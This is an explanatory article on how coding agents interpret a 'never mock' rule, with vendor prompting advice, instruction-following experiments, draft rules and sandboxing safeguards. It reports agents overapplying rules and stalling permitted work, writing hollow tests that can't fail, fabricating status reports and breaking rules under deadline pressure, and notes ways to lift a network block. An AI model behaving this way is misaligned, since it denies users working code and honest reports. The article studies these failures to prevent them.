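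A decision rule gives the model a test to apply to its situation. In one of OpenAI's samples, the model starts with a single broad search and searches again only in certain cases, such as when a required date is missing or the user has asked for a comprehensive list. Requiring a second search every time would waste one whenever the first found the answer, and banning it would leave some questions unanswered.

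The same guide describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts in "a literal and thorough manner", which is probably part of the reason for the advice. A slightly overbroad rule does little harm if the model interprets it loosely, but a literal model will apply it to every case the words cover. Anthropic's models may have changed in the same direction, since Anthropic lists "literal instruction following" among the topics that set Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 apart.

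Rules can also conflict. OpenAI warns that setting GPT-5.5 to reason for longer can lead to overthinking, unnecessary searches or worse output when its instructions conflict. Shihipar found such conflicts in records of Anthropic staff using Claude Code. A single request could include both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder first. An agent would face a similar problem with instructions that ban mocks and also require a test for every error, as the *KISS Sorcar* instructions do.

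OpenAI's later guides don't repeat the passage on absolute words, but their advice is mostly consistent with it. *Using GPT-5.6* recommends shorter prompts that contain each instruction only once. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced the amount of text processed by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional". They don't isolate the effect of forceful wording, because the advice also covers cutting repeated examples and simplifying tool descriptions.

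OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* is more relevant to a ban on mocks because it discusses instruction files directly. GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than OpenAI's previous models and can be more sensitive to instructions in AGENTS.md and skills. OpenAI "strongly" recommends checking these files for anything that could influence the model. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may cause the model to pause and block work early.

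OpenAI suggests telling the model that the user's explicit instructions take precedence over a skill. It also suggests asking the model to report when a skill makes it pause, leave work unfinished or depart from what the user wanted. The report should name the file, quote the instruction and separate what the instruction requires from how the model interpreted it. A developer could adapt this request to a ban on mocks. If the agent then omitted the test for a lost payment reply, the agent would report the ban as the cause, which public complaints so far have not established.

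For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asks developers to describe any project conventions that should guide how the model writes code. These would presumably include conventions about test doubles.

### Restraints that go too far

Anthropic's warning about "CRITICAL: You MUST" concerns an instruction to do something, rather than a prohibition such as a ban on mocks. But model makers have also described several prohibitions that models applied too widely.

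Anthropic reports that in code review, Opus 5 finds real bugs at a high rate and that its additional findings are mostly real too. But if instructed to "be conservative" or to report only severe issues, it may take this literally and report less. Anthropic recommends asking for every finding and filtering the results separately.

Approval rules can have a similar effect. OpenAI warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe actions that the user expects it to take. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher describes how such phrases accumulate when a developer adds strong language because a previous model acted without permission. GPT-6 Astra follows these instructions closely and may stop where the developer would have been happy for it to continue. Provencher is on the team behind Codex, OpenAI's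 coding agent, but the post isn't an official guide.

In his suggested line for AGENTS.md, Provencher tells the agent to run the local tests and fix failures without asking each time, and gives the reason that these tests "use disposable fixtures and have no production access". An agent could reasonably infer from this that it should ask before running a test that does have production access.

Google's example most resembles a ban on mocks. Google warns in its Gemini 3 guidance that a broad "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic logic. Suppose a user uploads an invoice for three bottles at $40 each and asks for the total, which the invoice doesn't state. Working out $120 is an inference, so a model that follows the rule literally might reply that the invoice contains no total, even though the developer presumably wrote the rule to prevent invented facts. "Mock" is similarly broad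 because it covers both the faked result the developer wants to stop and the stand-in for the payment company.

A prohibition can even make the unwanted behaviour more common. When developers turn off Opus 5's separate thinking step, the model occasionally includes internal formatting tags in its answers. Anthropic reports that a rule telling the model not to think makes this happen more often, and recommends deleting the rule. A general instruction to leave out internal tags also works better than one that mentions the thinking tags by name. This unusual technical fault is weak evidence about rules against mocks, but it is a good reason to test a prohibition before relying on it.

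### The makers' own prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI don't follow this advice consistently. One sample prompt that Anthropic offers for copying includes "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points", which is a matter of taste. In another, Claude "MUST read the file" before answering a question about it. The OpenAI guide that warns against unnecessary uses of "always" and "must" also has a sample for coding agents that begins "You must always start with an intermediary update".

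Some absolute rules are easier to defend. For agents that handle money, Anthropic recommends a block of text instructing Claude never to send a payment itself, even when a person says they have approved it. That fits OpenAI's category of actions that should never happen. But Anthropic tells developers whose agents are meant to send payments to leave out two of the sentences. It also advises developers to test the block, because it can change how Claude handles ordinary work, and warns that the text "doesn't enforce anything".

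Under this rule, an agent working on the renewal service shouldn't run a test that charges a live card, even if the project bans all test doubles.

Another of Anthropic's sample lines is "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests", with the explanation that doing so could lead to missing or faulty functions. The rule would protect the timeout test from an agent trying to delete `FakeCards`, but taken literally, it would also protect the hollow sign-up test.

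The most obvious inconsistency is in the advice about instruction files. In August 2026, a month after Shihipar's post, Anthropic's best-practice guide for Claude Code still suggested adding emphasis to CLAUDE.md, such as "IMPORTANT" or "YOU MUST", to improve adherence.

Both pieces of advice could be right. Emphasis presumably makes a model apply a rule more often, which helps if the model has been neglecting a good rule and does harm if the rule is wrong for the case. Suppose an agent is about to write 100 test doubles, of which 80 are bad and 20 are sound. If emphasis raises its compliance with a total ban from 70% to 95%, it prevents 20 more bad doubles and 5 more sound ones. (The figures are invented, and emphasis might not affect both kinds equally.)

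The Claude Code guide also says that when Claude repeatedly breaks a rule, the file is probably too long and the rule "is getting lost". A developer who has already tried capital letters could therefore try deleting other instructions.

Anthropic's advice on examples is mixed as well. In its general guide, Anthropic calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of Claude's output, while Shihipar writes that examples of how to use a tool constrain the newest models. These statements concern different uses of examples, so they don't strictly conflict, but they don't settle whether a rule about mocks should include an example of an acceptable double.

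The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasoning and rely on the model's judgement rather than give bare rules, but it keeps a few absolute rules. This is roughly OpenAI's distinction between judgement calls and invariants, applied to the model's whole character. The constitution doesn't determine how Claude will interpret "never mock" in a project's instruction file.

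### From tools to mocks

OpenAI's general guides for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 don't cover mocks, and neither does Anthropic's, so any conclusion about a ban on mocks is an inference. Some of the advice applies to such a ban more directly than the rest.

The distinction between invariants and judgement calls carries over well. "Tests must never charge a customer's card" holds in every case, and so does "the product must never present invented data as real". A test also shouldn't replace the behaviour it is meant to check. Choosing between a real database and an in-memory fake is a judgement call, because the answer depends on speed and on what the test needs to catch. So OpenAI's advice supports keeping "never" for some of what developers want from the ban, though not for doubles in general. (A later section covers how to word such a rule.)

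Anthropic recommends giving reasons as a general principle for its current models, so the advice can reasonably be applied to mocks. If the developer explains that tests must fail when the program is broken, an agent could infer that the hollow sign-up test is wrong even if its double has a harmless-sounding name, and that `FakeCards` is fine because the timeout test fails when the retry logic breaks.

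But the developer has to give the right reason. A sincere reason such as "Tests must match production" could still lead an agent towards the live payment service. Even a good reason may not limit the rule. Florenzano's published ban lists four reasons against mocks and still forbids all mocks, so an agent would have to decide whether the reasons create exceptions or only justify the ban.

Softening the wording is the least certain remedy. Anthropic's warning is about tools and skills on two named models, and the instruction it softens already has a condition, unlike "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" Changing that rule to "Don't use mocks in tests" makes it calmer but still forbids `FakeCards`. A gentler tone might make the agent more willing either to allow a sensible exception or to write another hollow test.

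The general argument for fewer rules is that newer models have better judgement, but developers who ban mocks have usually seen an agent misjudge when to use them. The makers' main examples are about comments, documentation and approvals. Shihipar doesn't report whether Anthropic's coding evaluations would detect a test that can't fail. The new instruction to match the surrounding code could make things worse in a project whose existing tests check little, because an agent following it would write more tests like them.

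Some evidence suggests that the ban is less necessary for newer models. Anthropic says Opus 5 completes full tasks "rather than leaving stubs or placeholders", where "stubs" seems to mean unfinished functions. If that is accurate, there is less placeholder output for a rule to prevent.

The makers also offer instructions that address the developer's complaints without mentioning mocks. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against a result from the session. In Anthropic's testing, this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6 not to write tests for small, reversible changes if they would merely mirror the code, and to make sure any tests it does write are meaningful. An agent could follow either instruction and still use a test double for the payment company.

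All this advice assumes that the developer knows which model will follow the rule. In a shared project, contributors may use different agents with the same AGENTS.md, and Provencher warns that guidance helpful to OpenAI's Sol or Luna models may overconstrain GPT-6 Astra. The maintainers can't test every model, so they can't rely on one tone to suit them all. Stating where the rule applies should help with most models, because it gives the same limits to those that follow instructions literally and those that follow them loosely.

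## What do experiments show about emphasis, negative rules and stated reasons?

No published experiment seems to have tested a ban on mocks. Studies of other rules suggest that models obey a plain command much more often than a neutral statement, that capital letters may add little, and that some models apply rules more rigidly than people do. Researchers have hardly tested whether stating a rule's purpose helps a model recognise an exception, which is the question that matters most for the ban.

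### Compliance and scope

An agent can err by breaking a rule where it should apply, such as by writing the hollow sign-up test under a ban on mocks, or by obeying a rule where it shouldn't apply, such as by deleting `FakeCards`. A compliance score counts only the first kind of error. An agent that never wrote a test double would score 100% under "never mock", even if it left payments untested or charged real cards. To measure how well agents judge when a rule applies, a study also needs cases where obeying the rule is a mistake.

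Most benchmarks leave such cases out, probably because they are hard to score. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests whether agents follow projects' contribution rules, but includes only mandatory rules that leave evidence a checker can inspect. The coding benchmark in *Harness-IF* (2026) gives an agent 25 to 35 rules at a time, each of which must be verifiable. These are sensible ways to measure compliance, but a benchmark that rewards only literal compliance can't detect overtriggering, because an agent that overtriggers still gets full marks.

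*RuleWeaver* (2026) comes closer to measuring scope. Its main test gives a model 200 complex rules, five of which bear on the question, and a second model judges whether the first applied those five correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led in the category for exceptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 led in the other five, so the model that is best at applying rules isn't necessarily best at recognising when they don't apply.

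### Does emphasis work?

Emphatic wording can change what a model does even when it adds no useful information. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that differed only in their descriptions. When one description added that the tool "should be called whenever possible", GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 72% of 516 cases and the other in 24%. When the description also called the tool the most effective one, the figures were 78% and 10.5%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a similar preference.

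Every request in that experiment needed one of the two tools, so it didn't test whether the same sentence would make a model call a tool it didn't need, which is the problem Anthropic warns about.

The evidence for capital letters is weaker. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) changed the case of words in the text given to 13 fairly small models. In every text model without a reasoning step, capitalised words got more weight in the model's internal calculations, but accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Models that reason before answering largely filtered out the effect. Coding agents mostly use such models, so "NEVER" may work little differently from "never". This is only a hint, because the experiment capitalised the answers to questions rather than rules.

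The best data on forceful wording come from Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of printer toner. Suppliers with an environmental certificate charged at least $5,200, and the others charged as little as $2,800. In one version, the system prompt said that a state regulation "now requires" certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. In another, it said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases. A third version kept the command but added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The table gives the share of trials in which five of the models chose a certified supplier:

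| Model | Command | Neutral statement | Command with small fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 40% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 32% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 19% | 62% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so it could be off by about ten points either way. Still, ten of the twelve models followed the plain command in every trial, while compliance with the neutral statement ranged from 19% to 100%.

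Part of that gap is probably a difference in meaning, since the neutral sentence doesn't say that buyers have to use certified suppliers. Similarly, compliance by Grok and DeepSeek fell sharply when the researchers changed "expects" to "recommends", but a recommendation is optional. The experiment is a good argument for stating a rule as a command, but not for shouting it, because most models had no room to improve on their compliance with the plain command.

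The closest result on misapplication concerns models' judgements rather than their actions. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked models whether sentences expressed an obligation, with and without words such as "must" and "ought to". For everyday situations with no real duty, GPT-4o said that 2% of sentences expressed an obligation without such words and 98% did with them. "Must not" had the same effect.

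Some increase in the ratings is reasonable, since "must" normally expresses an obligation. People's ratings also rose, from 1.9 to 3.3 on a scale of 0 to 5, but GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9 and hardly varied with the situation. If coding agents treat "must never mock" the same way, the wording could outweigh signs that a particular test double is harmless. This is speculative because the models are now old, and Park and colleagues didn't ask them to take any action. They did find that worked examples with reasoning reduced the bias.

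### Are prohibitions harder to follow?

The evidence that prohibitions backfire is weaker than their reputation suggests. According to *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers have studied negative instructions less than positive ones. The paper argues that a model can understand a ban and still violate it.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) shows that comparing just one negative wording with a positive one can mislead. It tested models on six wordings of a requirement to meet an exact count. One wording with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with the positive wording. Another with "avoid" made little difference, and "never" fell in between.

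The researchers then varied the positive sentence on nine models. Making it longer lowered scores by 6.7 points, and moving the target to a later position lowered them by 18.2. The worst "avoid" sentence scored only 2.9 points below the rearranged positive sentence, so most of the apparent penalty for negative wording could come from length and word order. A fair test of "never mock" against "use real objects" would have to control for both.

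Whether a rule fits a model's habits may matter more than how the rule is worded. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed coding rules over 99% of the time when the rules matched what they would have written anyway. Compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that went against their habits, regardless of the rules' format. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because the ban requires the model to suppress code it was about to write.

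If drsh4dow is right that models mock by default, agents will sometimes break a ban on mocks however it is worded. But these experiments measure only compliance. A model that has trouble following a prohibition might still apply it too widely when it does follow it.

### Do models recognise exceptions?

The closest result to a coding agent applying a mock ban too broadly comes from a study of everyday decisions. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 13 models and 303 people short scenarios with a policy and a reason to depart from it. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked the agent not to spend more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. The models almost always refused to buy it, while 92% of the people would buy it.

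People also adjusted their decisions to the size of the violation. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, and 91% would refuse one 15 miles outside it. The models refused nearly all of these deliveries. Across 60 combinations of scenario and severity, OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in every one, Claude models in all but two, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, in all but 12.

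This makes it more plausible that an agent would refuse to write a test with `FakeCards` because the file contains the rule "never mock", but it doesn't show how often that would happen. The models date from 2025 or earlier and gave yes-or-no answers to stories, whereas a coding agent can look at the existing tests or ask the developer. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most people would do. That standard is reasonable for a question about flour, but many developers would want a specialist's opinion on test doubles.

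Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced refusals only slightly, and prompting them to apply an ethical theory failed. Training worked much better. After DiSorbo and colleagues trained OpenAI models on as few as 50 human decisions with explanations, the models made more human-like exceptions in unrelated scenarios. Training on decisions with explanations was more effective than training on yes-or-no decisions alone.

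That gives some support to the idea that reasons help a model generalise, but the evidence is about training, and adding a sentence to CLAUDE.md doesn't train the model. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a prompt for the same problem, which has the model work out the user's goal and the type of rule before deciding. The model has to infer the purpose, so the paper also doesn't test what happens when the developer states it.

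Stating the exception itself has better support. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests voice assistants on calls where the right action can depend on how the caller sounds. The researchers added rules of the form "normally do X; if the caller sounds Y, do Z" to cases that lacked one. The rate of correct actions rose by 17 percentage points in both models. In one model, it also rose on calls where the caller was calm, so that model's gain didn't come from applying the exception to everybody. However, a language model wrote the rules knowing the right answers, which a developer writing a rule in advance wouldn't have.

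### Do reasons invite exceptions?

A developer might reasonably object that an agent can use a stated reason to justify an exception, which it can't do with a bare "never". If the file bans mocks because they hide problems between components, an agent trying to finish quickly can decide that its own mock hides nothing and use it.

The results on fines give this objection some support. Adding the small fine to the command cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. The fine equalled the $2,400 difference between the cheapest supplier and the cheapest certified one, and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule would cost less on average than following it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where more parents picked up their children late after the centres introduced a fine.

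But a fine is a consequence of breaking a rule, not the purpose of the rule. Five of the twelve models ignored the small fine and obeyed the command every time. Gemini returned to 100% obedience when the fine was large and an audit likely, so its behavior depended on the expected penalty, not just on having extra information. Telling a coding agent that "Reviewers sometimes reject tests with mocks" might have a similar effect to the small fine, whereas "A test must fail when the program is broken" gives the rule's purpose without mentioning a penalty.

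Agents can also find excuses outside a rule's stated reason. With the neutral wording and the small fine, an employee's mention of an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. In 96% of 6,743 violations across the experiments, the model mentioned the regulation and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. An instruction to follow the law "regardless of user request" helped some models much more than others, raising compliance under pressure by 76 points for Grok and 7 for GLM. That supports writing rules that exclude particular excuses, though it doesn't show that stating a reason creates them.

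Reasoning can also make a model stricter. When DiSorbo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, it refused and defended the rule by saying that spending the extra cent might upset the friend.

So the objection is plausible but largely untested. Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle it, which would give agents the same ban with and without its purpose, on tasks where some test doubles are legitimate and others make the test meaningless. It would count how often agents use a double they shouldn't and how often they avoid a legitimate one.

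### When rules multiply or conflict

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number grows. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scores 5,993 reports from an earlier benchmark, in which each instruction required the model to include a particular keyword. With 10 instructions, 24 model configurations followed between 92% and 100%. With 500, they followed between 7% and 69%.

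Few instruction files contain 500 rules, but problems start well before that. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews such experiments, describes one in which practically no answer from any of five models was free of violations once there were 80 rules. This sounds worse than it is. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it follows all 80 is:

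0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017

A model could therefore break at least one rule in 98% of its answers while almost always obeying any given rule. For a developer who cares mainly about one rule, the failure rate for that rule matters more.

A longer file doesn't necessarily reduce compliance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which CLAUDE.md usually told the agent to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. Compliance was 60%, 65%, 68% and 64% for files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, with no statistically detectable difference. The added lines were typical project guidance, whereas in the keyword experiment every instruction applied at once.

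McMillan also added a second file that forbade comments inside functions, which contradicted the instruction. Compliance was 64% with or without the contradiction. The type of task made more difference, with compliance at 45% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar and 71% when it built a new page. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session, though not steadily, and McMillan noticed this only during the analysis.

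The comment is a trivial marker that belongs in every function, so the experiment has no case where adding it would be an error. The instruction also came with a reason every time (an internal audit system needed the marker), so the results can't show whether the reason helped.

Agents sometimes follow instructions they should ignore. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices, unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. A benchmark that measured only compliance with the file would have counted those choices as successes.

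### Instruction files in real projects

Instruction files seem to change how agents work more than how often they succeed. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four combinations of agent and model 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the developers' own instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files the agents generated themselves lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23%.

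The agents generally followed the files, and the extra cost came from more exploring, testing and reasoning. By contrast, an experiment by Lulla and colleagues linked an AGENTS.md file to 29% less running time. Neither finding is much evidence about mocks. Gloaguen and colleagues judged success with tests prepared in advance, so a useless test written by the agent would not change its score.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of individual rules. The study collected 6,541 agent commits from 268 projects, extracted the instructions that applied at the time, and used a language model to write a script to check each instruction. Agents followed 54% of the 2,053 checkable instructions in every relevant commit and 37% in none. Compliance averaged 49% for testing instructions and 64% for instructions about how to write the code.

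The all-or-nothing pattern arises partly because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit. But both the pattern and the lower figure for testing persisted among instructions with at least five. A more serious problem is that only 71% of the 94 scripts the researchers examined by hand did what the instruction required. Many of the faulty ones accepted only the example given in the instruction. The study also has no comparison without the files, so some of the instructions agents "followed" may have described what they would have done anyway.

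Even a correct script checks only whether code follows a rule's literal wording. Voria and colleagues also don't report a separate result for mocks, and they describe the earlier check by Hora and Robbes as anecdotal.

Umans' *Can coding agents actually follow your codebase's rules?* reports a smaller experiment on how agents write tests. The company had nine combinations of model and coding tool write tests for 431 lines of its own code. It ran each combination once, so differences between them could be luck. Umans was not fully neutral, since it had already argued that agents drift from a project's conventions without explicit rules and checks, but it published its testing rules and detailed scores.

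Seven of the nine followed a rule about comment style almost perfectly. Only one tried to follow a rule about keeping fixtures in a shared file, and it moved just one of its three fixtures. An agent can easily follow the comment rule line by line, but it has to organise its work differently to follow the fixture rule.

The rules asked for tests of user-visible behaviour and didn't mention mocks. That allows a test double for a payment company, but not a test that exercises no real behaviour. GPT-5.1 Codex, running in Cursor, wrote only four tests, which covered 54% of the code and "leaned heavily on mocks instead of exercising real behavior". Those tests scored 100% both for comment style and for checking outputs rather than internal details.

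## How can the ban be rewritten and enforced?

A better rule forbids invented results and tests that can't fail, and lists the test doubles the project uses. An agent may still misread or break the rule, so the project also needs safeguards that don't depend on the agent following it.

### Four drafts

The verdicts on these drafts come from reasoning about what their wording permits. Nobody has tested the drafts by running agents on them.

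Each draft has to cope with the renewal service's clock, email, database and payment company. It also has to forbid two abuses. One is a test that replaces the code under test, for instance by putting a double in place of `with_retry` in the timeout test. The other is product code that invents a result when a call fails:

```python
def charge(self, customer, amount, key):       # in PaymentClient
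    try:
        return self.api.charge(customer, amount, key)
    except Timeout:
        return Charge(customer, amount)        # keep the renewal going
```

If the payment company doesn't answer, this code reports a charge that may never have happened. The timeout doesn't reach `with_retry`, so the program never tries again. If the charge failed, the customer gets a free month and a receipt for a payment they didn't make.

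Draft 1 is the blanket ban:

```text
Never use mocks.
```

Taken literally, with "mock" meaning any double, this draft leaves only the database tested as it should be. The agent can partly work around the lack of a stub clock by creating a subscription that expires today, but it can't test a 31 January renewal before that date. It can't use a spy to count receipts. It can test an ordinary charge in Stripe's sandbox, but not a lost reply from Stripe. The draft does forbid a double for `with_retry`, but it doesn't clearly forbid the invented charge, since few programmers would call that line a mock.

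Draft 2 adds the reason:

```text
Never use mocks. A test has to fail when the program is broken, and nobody
should mistake invented data for a real result.
```

The reason is an improvement because it covers the invented charge. It is also consistent with using `FakeCards`, but the first sentence still includes "never", so agents may differ on whether to infer an exception.

Draft 3 separates the product from its tests:

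```text
Product code: never return invented data or report unfinished work as done.
If a call to another service fails, raise an error.

Tests: never replace the behaviour that the test should check. You may use
test doubles (mocks, stubs, fakes) for the clock and for systems outside this
program. A test must never charge a card, email a real person or change live
data.
```

Draft 3 permits all the sound tests and forbids both abuses. Its weakness is that the database is also a system outside the program, so the rule allows the agent to replace it with a stub. The hollow sign-up test did that, so an agent could argue that the test complies.

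Draft 4 names the doubles and says what to do in an unclear case:

```text
Product code: never return invented data or report unfinished work as done.
If a call to another service fails, raise an error.

Tests: before writing one, name a fault in the program that would make it
fail. If you can't, redesign the test. Then choose its dependencies from this
table:

| Dependency        | In tests                                      |
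|-------------------|-----------------------------------------------|
| Clock             | FixedClock                                    |
| Email             | MailSpy; check the recipient, amount and count |
| Database          | Real engine in a disposable container         |
| Payment company   | FakeCards                                     |
| Our own functions | Real                                          |

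For anything else, use the real thing if it is fast, free, repeatable and
harmless. Otherwise use a double and say why in a comment.
If you can't tell whether a call is harmless, don't make it. Finish the other
tests and report the one you left out.
```

An agent can't name a bug in `sign_up` that would make the hollow test fail. `with_retry` is one of the project's own functions, so the test uses the real function instead of a double.

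| Case | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub clock (sound) | Forbids | Unclear | Allows | Requires |
| Email spy (sound) | Forbids | Unclear | Allows | Requires |
| Real test database (sound) | Allows | Allows | Allows, but also allows a stub | Requires |
| `FakeCards` (sound) | Forbids | Unclear | Allows | Requires |
| Test replaces the code under test (abuse) | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
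| Product invents data when a call fails (abuse) | Unclear | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

Draft 4 has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. It is about 125 words long, compared with three for draft 1, and somebody has to update it when the service gains a dependency. A bad row would spoil every test that relied on it. The rows also suit tests of `renew` better than tests of its parts. A test of the real email component can't use `MailSpy`, because that would replace the component being tested. The agent therefore has to notice that the first instruction takes precedence over the table.

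The last two lines matter most when the agent works unattended, because skipping a test and reporting it does less harm than guessing wrong about a live call.

### Questions before a double

Draft 4's question about faults comes from Superpowers, Jesse Vincent's collection of agent skills. Superpowers had more than 271,000 GitHub stars in August 2026, so its wording probably reaches more agents than any single project's instruction file.

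The older of its two testing guides, *testing anti patterns*, has three "Iron Laws", each beginning with a capitalised NEVER. The agent must never test the behaviour of a mock, add methods to the product that only tests use, or mock something without understanding its dependencies. These laws forbid misuse but not test doubles themselves, which is roughly the distinction that OpenAI's advice on absolute words would suggest.

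Before mocking a method, the agent has to ask what side effects the real method has and whether the test depends on any of them. These two questions lead it to the right kind of double without naming one. For the payment company, the real method takes money and records the idempotency key. The timeout test depends on that record, so the agent needs something like `FakeCards` rather than a stub with a preset answer.

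The guide tells an unsure agent to first run the test with the real implementation and see what happens. This is sensible for a function that writes a settings file, but a payment test with a live key would charge a card. Draft 4 instead tells an unsure agent not to make the real call.

Vincent himself called the guide "a bad skill" in *superpowers 4* (2025) because it was about what not to do, when it should have said what to do and added notes on the dangers. He rebuilt it in July 2026 as a set of positive rules, and a September copy of his *test-driven-development skill (obra/superpowers)* reduces them to two principles: every test names the break it catches, and every test exercises the real thing. The agent must state which change to the product would make the test fail, and check that the expected answer doesn't come from the code under test. For the timeout test, the change might be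 using a new key for each attempt. No change to the product would make the hollow sign-up test fail, or the test that replaced `shop.total`. The first requirement therefore rules out both tests but allows `FakeCards`, without using the word "mock".

The new guide is still unclear about assertions on mocks. It says that "the mock earns no assertions", but a few paragraphs later it tells the agent to check arguments and call counts when they matter. Both instructions are right if the first means that a test shouldn't merely confirm that the double is there. But an agent that takes the first literally could decide not to check that `MailSpy` recorded one receipt.

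Its parent skill includes the rule "no mocks unless unavoidable" and illustrates it with two tests of a retry function. The bad test uses a mock that fails twice and then succeeds. The good test replaces the mock with a short handwritten function that behaves the same way, which is still a double by Meszaros's definition. The good test is better because it checks the returned value as well as the number of attempts. So even here "mock" has a narrower meaning than in draft 1.

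Vincent still uses emphasis. The skill's Iron Law, in capitals, forbids writing product code without a failing test first, and he has some evidence that surrounding it with arguments helps. Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026) record that he tried deleting the section that explained why tests should come first. Under pressure to write the code straight away, agents tested first in 8 of 10 runs with the section and 5 of 10 without it. Chance could easily produce a gap that size in so few runs, though he reports a similar effect with both Claude and Codex. He then put each argument next to the excuse it answers.

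According to the June 2026 notes, a flat "don't do X" works when an agent knows what to do but takes a shortcut. It backfires when the problem is the form of the agent's output, and a worked example is more effective there. Bad mocking can be either kind of problem. An agent that mocks the database because the real one won't start is taking a shortcut, so a prohibition may help. An agent that writes an unrealistic payment stub needs to see a good one, which is why draft 4 points to `FakeCards` by name.

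Vincent also recommends testing a phrasing before adopting it, by running the same task several times with the instruction and several times without it, and reading every result. For a ban on mocks, the task could be the timeout test, and ten runs of each draft would take an afternoon at most.

However, some copies still use the older wording. Another version of *testing anti patterns*, in a collection called hyperpowers, calls the three laws "absolute" and gives the agent "LOW FREEDOM" in applying them.

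### What wording cannot guarantee

A model may not follow even a well-written rule. Anthropic explains that Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a message after the system prompt, with "no guarantee of strict compliance". If two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily, so if a developer adds draft 4 but forgets to delete "never mock" from another file, Claude could follow either rule.

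The rule may never reach the agent. According to release notes collected by Releasebot, Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md directly, but only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. A rule can also disappear during a long session. When Claude Code condenses a conversation to save space, it keeps only the first 20,000 characters of each skill. One user's agent lost a five-round limit on fixes this way and went through 18 rounds on a single task.

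Better wording can greatly improve compliance without guaranteeing it. In one of Vincent's test scenarios, agents skipped the design document in 24 of 24 runs. After he rewrote the skill to require one, they skipped it in 3 of 24. That failure rate would be good for a testing convention but far too high for a rule against charging customers.

### Keys, networks and live tests

The most effective way to prevent a live charge is to keep the live key off any machine where an agent works. The test that built a real `PaymentClient` would then fail or use the sandbox, no matter how the agent interpreted the ban. The key has to be removed even if no one mentions it to the agent, since Wisp's agent found a live password in an old settings file. Anthropic lists settings that block particular files and commands or confine Claude Code to a sandbox (here, a restricted area of the computer). The software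 enforces these settings whatever Claude decides.

Withholding keys doesn't improve any test. An agent without a key may skip the payment test or write one that checks nothing. Withholding keys also doesn't protect services that need no key, such as a mail server that accepts messages from any machine in the office.

Blocking the network catches some of those. For Python, a plugin called pytest-socket makes a test fail when it tries to connect to a forbidden address. The renewal service's tests need the database container on the same machine, so the project would allow only that machine, using a setting from GitHub's *A plugin to use with Pytest to disable or restrict socket*:

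```ini
[pytest]
addopts = --allow-hosts=127.0.0.1
```

A test that tried to reach the payment company would stop with an error showing the forbidden host and the allowed one. This catches both deliberate connections and forgotten ones, like the unscripted message that Debbie O'Brien's app sent to a paid model.

The block has several gaps. A developer or agent can lift it for one test with the `enable_socket` marker, and Debian's *pytest_socket.py* includes an option that lifts it for the whole run. According to PyPI's *Pytest Plugin to disable socket calls during tests*, the block covers calls made through Python's own socket interface, so it probably wouldn't stop connections made by a browser or other program that the test starts. It probably also wouldn't stop connections through a tunnel, which makes a live database appear at a local address.

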